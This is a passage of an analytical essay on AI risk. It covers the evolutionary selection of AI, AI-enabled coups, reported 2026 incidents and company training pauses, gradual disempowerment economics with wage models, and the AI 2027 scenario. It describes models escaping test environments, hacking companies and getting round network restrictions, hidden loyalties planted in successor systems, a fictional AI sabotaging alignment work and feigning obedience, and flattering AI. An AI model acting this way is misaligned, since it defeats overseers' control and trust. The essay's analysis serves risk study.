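Competition might also change what AI systems are like. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies use different systems, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

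Hendrycks expects the AI systems that spread to be "selfish", meaning that they multiply their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy them. If such agents start as 1% of the total and their ratio to the others grows by 10% each generation, they will be the majority after 49 generations. This could happen quickly, because developers can replace software much faster than animals breed.

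If fines and lost customers instead put the lawbreaking agents 10% behind in each generation, then by the same arithmetic they will die out. Lewontin's conditions are enough for selection to happen, but they don't determine which traits it favours.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, consider this the argument's main weakness. They compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, where people decide which animals reproduce and can choose docile ones. Developers also foresee some of the effects of a change, redesign systems from scratch and borrow ideas from unrelated ones, none of which happens in ordinary natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

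In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry recounts that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with breeding too reassuring, because developers breed AI for intelligence, which affects whether they can control it, while farmers breed cows for milk, which does not. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. That example is weak because a chess program has no information about anything except the game. Boudry also points out that models' scores on alignment tests have improved because buyers want well-behaved systems. But breeders can select only for what they see. A farmer can see when a dog bites, but a developer who selects for good test results may get systems that are good only at tests.

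The two sides mostly disagree about how close feral AI is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying cheap measures against irreversible harm. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh argue that regulators first need a way to measure when a system has become able to evolve. Until one exists, neither side can show that it is right.

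### Obedient AI and the seizure of power

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group gets what they want because the AI obeys them, whereas nobody does in the routes described so far. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control in a way that would exclude such a coup, since somebody is still in charge, even though everyone else would have lost control.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how AI could help a few people seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Someone planning a coup has to persuade soldiers to join. In established democracies, soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so few coups are attempted. If AI systems and robots could do all this work and obeyed one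 person, that person would not need to persuade anyone. Strikes and civil disobedience would also achieve less, because the new ruler could replace the strikers.

AI could come to obey the wrong person without any secrecy. A head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces. During a crisis, an army might rush to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the commander, without anyone having decided which takes priority when the two conflict.

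Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could order that AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and years later the armed forces might buy one of them. Outside testers might not find the loyalty if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

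A third possibility is that a few people with sole access to the most capable AI systems could use them to design weapons and secretly build their own force, even if the armed forces did not yet use AI. If the armed forces already had robots, the group could hack them. The group would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

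All these routes require AI far more capable than today's, and those that rely on robots need machines that can fully replace soldiers. Secret loyalties are hard to create at present because they take a lot of technical work and the resulting deception is easy to discover. Detection methods may also improve as fast as concealment methods. The danger depends heavily on one group getting well ahead, because rivals with similar systems could keep one another in check.

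That last point conflicts with the race model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce the pressure to cut corners. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to buy military AI from several suppliers. Fewer competitors would usually make a race safer but a coup easier. (Experts have since rated competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power as separate risks.)

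A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that plotters would have to trust their AI with the seizure of power and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*.

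OpenAI acted first, announcing in August that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. Stricter security had already caused significant costs and delays, and new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. According to *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, chief executive Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

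Anthropic first said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within two weeks, however, it disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading companies to reveal a pause.

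On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). He proposed that companies keep developing AI until their models approached dangerous capabilities, then slow or stop until effective safeguards were in place. Companies would also adopt common standards, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees would check compliance. Two days later, President Trump rejected new guardrails and said that only China was happy about the concern over AI.

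OpenAI's second pause began after an incident on 20 September, when a model that was supposed to be offline got round the network restrictions and sent a request for help to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that this could not happen. It stopped the affected training run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports. Training resumed on 1 October, after eleven days in which the company found and fixed previously unknown flaws, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*.

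The pauses show that companies in a close race can sometimes be careful, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest race model. In that model, a team that knows it is barely ahead of a rival should take almost no precautions. Yet two leading companies each stopped valuable work without any agreement that the other would do the same. Perhaps a delay of a few weeks did them little harm, or perhaps they feared lawsuits and regulation after their models had hacked other companies.

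But these were fairly easy tests. The pauses were short, most of them covered only part of the companies' work, and OpenAI's second pause followed a specific fault that engineers could fix. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Singh writes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that in late October METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Nobody yet knows whether a company would hold back for a year while a rival overtook it. The mechanism the petitioners wanted would matter most in that situation. It still does not exist, although OpenAI now supports mandatory national safety requirements.

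A pause by American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Altman has said that the industry would need the US government's help with international coordination, according to The Straits Times. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, but also to keep their lead in AI as large as possible. Both aims have some support in the race model, where a leader that is far enough ahead can take full precautions and less hostility makes everyone safer. In practice the aims conflict, because a country that sees its rival trying to extend a lead is likely to become more hostile and hurry more.

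Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Neither government has announced a limit on AI development that the other could verify, so each still has the same reasons to hurry.

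## Economic displacement and the gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control through ordinary decisions to replace them with something cheaper or better. This could happen without a race, a coup or an AI system that seeks power. Every company, ministry and household that makes such a decision may be acting sensibly, and every AI system may do what its owner asked.

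### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though very imperfectly. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't function without people. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society has always had it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work, workers lose this income unless someone redirects it to them, and businesses have less reason to make what those workers want.

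States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that depended on skilled workers and willing recruits had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run on AI to a "rentier state", which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and so can be less attentive to its citizens.

A less familiar argument is that people could also lose influence over culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. A small early example is "Sydney", an erratic persona of Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text could later bring out the same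 persona in other companies' models.

As in the Production Web, competition pushes all three towards automation. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Expectations can have the same effect. If students think AI will soon read medical scans, fewer of them train as radiologists, and hospitals then have more reason to automate.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The Production Web ends in absolute disempowerment, but the general argument holds without it, since permanent relative disempowerment would already be a loss of control.

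### From lost wages to lost leverage

Suppose a country has a national income of 1,000, of which 600 is wages, and its government taxes all income at 30%. Wages provide 180 of the government's 300 in revenue. If half the workforce goes on strike, the government loses 90, nearly a third of its revenue, and much of the country's production stops.

Twenty years later, AI has tripled national income to 3,000, but wages have fallen to 300. The government now collects 900, only 90 of it from wages. The same strike would cost it 45, or 5% of its revenue, and the machines would keep running. A threat by one large AI company to move abroad would be more serious, so ministers have good reason to listen to that company when they write laws on AI, competition and tax.

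The government can easily afford to replace the lost wages with a universal payment. This would solve the problem of income but could make the political problem worse, because citizens would depend on the government for money when it no longer depends on their earnings. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, just as the state is losing its reasons to serve people. Companies and officials can also use their wealth and AI systems to persuade the public that the arrangement is fair, much as the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes.

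It is uncertain how closely this would follow the history of oil states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the two Gulf states. They are better examples of countries whose citizens live comfortably but have little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. However, Norway's government still needs people to do the country's work.

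### When wages rise first and fall later

Whether wages would fall depends on which tasks machines can do and how quickly capital accumulates. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat work as many small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks, and people do the rest. They define AGI strictly as AI that can do every task people can.

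Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do and K the stock of capital, which includes computers and robots. With a workforce of 1 and the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, including a limited ability to substitute one task for another, the model gives:

output = 0.5 / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]

wage = 2 × [output × (1 − Φ)]²

These formulas apply while labour is scarce, that is, while K is larger than Φ/(1 − Φ). Once that no longer holds, workers and machines are interchangeable, output is 0.5 × (K + 1), and the wage is 0.5, the same as the return on a unit of capital. The table's first column uses the model's starting values, and the later columns follow an invented path.

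| Tasks that machines can do | 61% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Output (start = 100) | 100 | 146 | 225 | 366 | 608 |
| Wage (start = 100) | 100 | 125 | 132 | 87 | 36 |
| Labour's share of income | 66% | 56% | 38% | 16% | 4% |

Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of work that only people can do, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. In this example, the first effect is larger until machines can do about 80% of tasks. The next step halves the tasks left for people, so twice as many workers are available for each. At full automation, a worker earns about a third of the original wage in an economy six times as large.

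Labour's share of income falls from the start, even while wages rise. Workers could therefore lose economic leverage for years while getting richer, and a government that watched only wages would notice the problem late.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing. | Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise roughly in step. |
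| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years. | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation. Growth eventually settles at 18% a year. |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years. | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and growth takes off sooner. |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains. | Wages collapse, then start to grow again around year 9, once capital has caught up. |

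The last scenario shows that if automation outpaces investment, wages can collapse while many tasks still require people. With the same parameters, in an economy that never runs out of human tasks, the model predicts that wages keep growing in the long run only if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow fastest at 9%. These parameters also imply economic growth far above anything in history, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not a safe rate of automation for real economies.

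The outlook for wages is worse when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to their model. If that resource accounts for a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years, even in the business-as-usual scenario. Capital cannot accumulate indefinitely in this version, so automation always overtakes capital accumulation.

The economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. In the long-run model in his paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025), AGI allows computers to do all economically valuable work, but computing power remains scarce enough for human work to be worth paying for. Average wages end up higher than before AGI. However, no worker can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them, while the rest of the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. The two models predict different wages, but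 in both of them full automation reduces labour's share of income, which matters most for the loss of leverage.

Neither model can predict when this would happen. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and puts the world's computers at a peak of about 10^21 and the long-run limit at perhaps 10^54. By these estimates, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of today's computers. If total computing power doubled every year, computers would need 16 to 23 years to match the brains. This comparison assumes that computers use computation as efficiently as brains do.

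### Would people still be needed?

One objection is based on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. In the same way, people could keep the work at which AI's advantage is smallest.

That is a good reason to expect some paid work to remain, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage, particularly if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy. It also doesn't protect labour's share of income. Restrepo points out that if only people could supply something essential, their limited numbers would hold back the whole economy, so it would be worthwhile to use computers for that work too. The only work left entirely to people would be work the economy can grow without. Human advantages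 may also be temporary. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people can still earn money by checking AI's output where mistakes create legal liability, but machines that simulate the physical world could eventually take over much of that work too.

Customers might also insist on human service. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that customers would still prefer people if AI were much better, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people who are good at coordination move into teams of AI workers and stay employed, while other workers leave employment and human wages fall.

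Reserving jobs for humans would help most where the job itself carries authority. Reserving judgeships, for example, preserves some human control whatever happens to wages, provided the judges decide cases themselves. If they sign whatever an AI system drafts, the policy protects only their salaries.

### Who would own the machines?

A more serious objection is that wages are not the only source of income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income still goes to people. In the last column of the wage table, 96% of income goes to the owners of capital. If everybody owned an equal share, the average person would be six times as rich as at the start. The owners would not need to understand the economy, since AI could invest for them.

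On this view, power would probably become concentrated in a few heads of state, executives and large shareholders, rather than be lost by everyone. Those few would have strong reasons to avoid losing control themselves. The essay estimates that all humans losing power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

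This objection largely rebuts the claim that competition alone would disempower all of humanity. But it gives little reason to think that people who own no shares would keep their influence, and most of the world's population owns few or none. Owners also rely on courts and governments to enforce their property rights, so their position is secure only if the state still works for them.

Owners might also keep their wealth without being in control. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that purely economic solutions ignore where human preferences come from. If AI-made culture shapes what owners want, they can spend freely on things they would once have considered worthless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar scenario as the most convincing version of the argument. Hundreds of companies compete to sell AI that subtly flatters its users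 and plays down long-term dangers, and most customers come to prefer it to AI that tells them the truth. None of these systems seeks power, but all are slightly misaligned. It is unclear how long this misalignment would last, because the same companies would have very capable AI to help them find and correct it.

### Votes, laws and resistance

Citizens could also vote to tax AI, share out its profits or keep people in important posts. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys the options at three stages, from AI as a tool to AI that does all essential work. The need for redistribution is greatest at the last stage, when workers have the least economic leverage to demand it. Laws passed early, while governments still depend on workers, would therefore have a better chance of succeeding.

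Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh more broadly, because they include only feedback that makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Past technologies met with strikes, political movements and changes in the law. People also react to what they expect. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

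An uncontested decline in human influence looks unlikely for these reasons, but conflict might not restore that influence. Protesters might win strict limits on automation, or a frightened government might buy AI to police them. Politicians also can't rely on payments to win consent. *What is Work For?* (2026) notes that welfare benefits have failed to stop workers displaced by technology from moving towards populist parties. If people want status and purpose from work as well as income, a government could replace all their lost income and still face a revolt.

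### The Citrini scenario

A more dramatic version of the economic scenario reached investors in February 2026. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo from June 2028. Citrini describes it in the preface as "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the story, companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI agents. They spend the savings on more AI, which lets them dismiss more people. The dismissed workers cut their spending and fall behind on their mortgages. Software companies default on their loans because customers now use AI to write their own programs. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%. Output still looks healthy in the national accounts, but the memo calls it "Ghost GDP" because the income goes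 to the owners of computing power and never reaches households.

The memo appeared on a Sunday. IBM's shares fell about 13% the next day, according to the newsletter *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), and another newsletter, *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, reports a 9% fall at the investment firm KKR. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Worries about AI had already lowered share prices several times over the previous year, so the memo was probably a trigger and not the whole cause. The reaction suggests investors were nervous, but it has no bearing on whether the story is plausible.

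Economists mostly attacked its logic. The trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that measured output equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises, at least one of these must rise too, so total demand cannot collapse. The scenario would require the owners of AI to leave their profits unspent, according to the summary of the firm's case in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The firm also argued that mass automation would drive up the price of computing until people became cheaper for some tasks.

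Others thought the story stopped too early. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* objects that it leaves out what happens to demand once intelligence becomes much cheaper. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) predicts that remarkable new products will tempt people to spend. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* accepts that AI might take people's jobs but argues that governments would know how to deal with any resulting slump.

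These are strong objections to the crash, but they don't address the shift of income away from households. Cheaper goods help households only if they have income left to spend. Suppose output rises from 100 to 150 while household consumption falls from 70 to 60, and the other 90 is mostly investment in chips, power stations and data centres. Total spending still matches output and there is no recession, but most of the economy now works to expand AI.

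The "Engels' pause" in Britain is a partial precedent. The economist Robert Allen gave this name to a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Workers eventually gained, but employers still needed their labour throughout.

### What the labour figures show

By late 2026, nothing like Citrini's crisis had occurred. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, although employers shed a net 6,000 jobs that month. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that the bank counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than a million people a month.

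The bank also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the industry's trend since 2022 would imply. The two figures should not be netted against each other, because they cover different periods and the first counts announcements while the second estimates employment above a trend. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count excludes jobs that they leave unfilled. Such counts are also erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

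Estimates of AI's net effect on employment are small. Goldman Sachs calculated earlier in 2026 that AI removed about 25,000 jobs a month from American payroll growth by replacing workers and added 9,000 by assisting them, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month adds up to roughly 0.1% of American jobs over a year.

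The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries and found an even smaller effect. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of surveyed companies using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those not using it. A third of the AI users that had cut staff said AI had played some part, or under 4% of all companies using AI.

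The evidence is stronger for people starting their careers. In Goldman's study of more than 800 occupations, those with ten percentage points more exposure to AI had annual employment growth only 0.1 points lower across all workers in the United States, Canada and France. For entry-level workers, the gap ranged from just over 0.2 points in the United States to more than 0.6 in Australia, according to Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed*. Among employers in the OECD survey that attributed cuts at least partly to AI, 47% said inexperienced staff had been hit harder, and 9% said the opposite. These are correlations and employers' impressions, and other causes of weak graduate hiring could explain part of the pattern. But we would expect the same pattern if companies were automating junior work first, and doing so could leave them short of experienced people later.

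Labour's share of income would be a better indicator of leverage than the number of jobs. Bank of America's analysts said in February that this share had been falling steadily in the United States, but the fall is hard to attribute to AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites earlier research that found much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from companies' power to charge higher prices, not from machines.

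### Losing jobs and losing control

These figures don't measure people's control over decisions, since a dismissed call-centre worker can still vote and an official can keep a job while losing any real say. To detect this loss of influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised.

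Some researchers look for the beginnings of this loss in how people use AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a system that can only give advice. Its influence grows as the user stops questioning that advice, so a pre-launch test that finds no single answer can do much harm will miss the danger. A minister might check every recommendation in the first year and one in twenty by the fifth, while keeping the same formal powers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, connects such habits to the wider economy. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, their methods will spread even if what they produce no longer reflects human values. That connection is still a conjecture, and chatbot conversations cannot show whether a whole society has lost influence.

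Permanent disempowerment is even harder to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki require both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way to ever regain it. Unemployment of 10% would not by itself show that a country meets either condition, and both could hold in a country with full employment.

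## Written scenarios and simulation games

Writing a story can expose questions that a list of risks leaves open. A writer who combines an intelligence explosion, an AI race and misaligned AI in one story has to decide which comes first, who notices and what each side does next. If AI speeds up research at one company, the writer must also decide how far behind its rivals are, because that determines whether the company could stop without being overtaken when something goes wrong. Grey and Segerie's survey sorts risks by cause in its main text and includes two stories, the Production Web and AI 2027, in an appendix.

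### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely read story of this kind. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains each of its models mainly to help build the next one. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a few months behind.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of algorithmic progress (people alone = 1) | What the system can do |
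|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly but fails at simple long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Writes code better than any human |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Does AI research better than any human |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but progress is only four times as fast as people could manage alone, because people still choose most of the experiments and the company has limited chips. By September, Agent-4 is also better than people at choosing experiments, and chips are the main constraint.

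China steals Agent-2 in February, which keeps the race close. In September, Agent-3, which helps monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been putting some of its ability into sabotaging the work. OpenBrain's safety staff want to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and in October a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

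In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4, and the successor becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because it gains more by seeming obedient. In 2028 the American and Chinese AI systems, both misaligned, arrange what looks like a peace deal. Robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030, once the AI no longer needs people, it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

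In the other ending, the committee slows the project for a few months. OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and its next systems turn out to be aligned, though nobody has had time to verify this. A small group of people may still end up with enormous power.

The group wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and it discarded the draft and started again many times. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Separate research supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the AI's goals. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the computing forecasts went more or less directly into the story, but the timeline and takeoff forecasts came later. By then, changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work, so those forecasts mainly explained the reasoning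 behind dates the group had already chosen.

For the second ending, the group tried for some time to write a version in which people had years, not months, to solve alignment, but could not make the international politics believable. Their difficulty is notable because they knew the subject well and wanted to describe such a future, but it is not evidence that one is impossible.

### Detail and likelihood

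Lifland said the group aimed to make the story as plausible as possible at its level of detail, though a vaguer story would be more likely to come true. For example, the group had to give its misaligned AI a particular goal, and chose one in which the AI values things that are normally useful as means, such as power, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Lifland also thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few resources. A reader who finds the biological weapon far-fetched may therefore agree with Lifland, but that objection alone is not a reason to doubt the takeover.

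A writer who chooses the most likely event at every step can leave out too many extraordinary events. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. The writer would include none in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, even though the chance of at least one in that time is 63% (1 − 0.97^33). Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably had too few such events, although each one would have been easy for critics to attack.

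A detailed scenario is less likely to come true than a general claim, but it is easier to check. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that China would start to merge its AI research into one national project in mid-2026, and anyone could check by that summer whether it had. By contrast, nothing that happens in the next few years could refute the claim that "competition with China will make AI more dangerous".

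### How the story compares with events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a year of progress in the AI 2027 scenario would take about eighteen months.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
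| Annualised revenue of $18 billion at the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached it in October |
| The leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. The result for a single measurement can also depend on which projection it is compared with. METR's coding time horizon, at an 80% success rate, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model in which AI overtakes human coders in March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

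By August, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70–90% in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It judged the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the next, "China Wakes Up", mostly wrong. As far as the group could tell, China had not merged its AI projects. American companies' security was also worse than in the story. The group called its forecast of public concern its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase.

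The plot depends most on how much AI speeds up research. The group expected AI to make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the group's figure but measures something slightly different. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration.

Nothing comparable to the committee's vote has happened. When OpenAI and Anthropic had serious incidents in 2026, both paused some of their training without a government committee telling them to. This is only weak evidence against the scenario's "race" ending, because the companies' models had broken into other companies' systems, which is much harder to explain away than odd test results, and no rival stood to gain control of the future during a pause of a few weeks.

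The graders were also scoring their own predictions, and the part of the scenario they scored was the most ordinary. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends. Nobody can yet check whether research will speed up fiftyfold or whether an AI system will secretly shape its successor. A good score so far is a reason to take the group's near-term forecasts seriously, but it lends much less support to the later parts of the scenario.

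### Changing dates

The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI when the project began, not a confident prediction. He thought AGI was as likely to arrive before it as after. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was about 2031. The whole team still regarded 2027 as close to the most likely single year, which can fall before the median because the remaining probability is spread over the later years. Few readers kept this distinction in mind, and the group sometimes blurred it too. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), for example, quotes Kokotajlo as predicting AI that is better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so".

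In the AXRP interview, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030 and Lifland's was 2035. Their medians were 2029 and 2032 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo then moved his automated coder median earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier still.

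The forecasters' ranges are much wider than these shifts. In the interview, Lifland gave a 20% chance of an automated coder by about the end of 2027 and a 25% chance that it would take until the late 2030s or longer. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the group, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports the group's stated range for superintelligence as one to ten years. It also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks today's systems are nowhere near matching people's general abilities.

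Since August, the group has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to test. If governments or companies slow development and no automated coder arrives by 2030, the forecast may still have been right.

### The argument over the timeline model

The main technical criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined how the group had extrapolated METR's time horizons. About 40–45% of the forecast's weight was on a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal worked out the equation:

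H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

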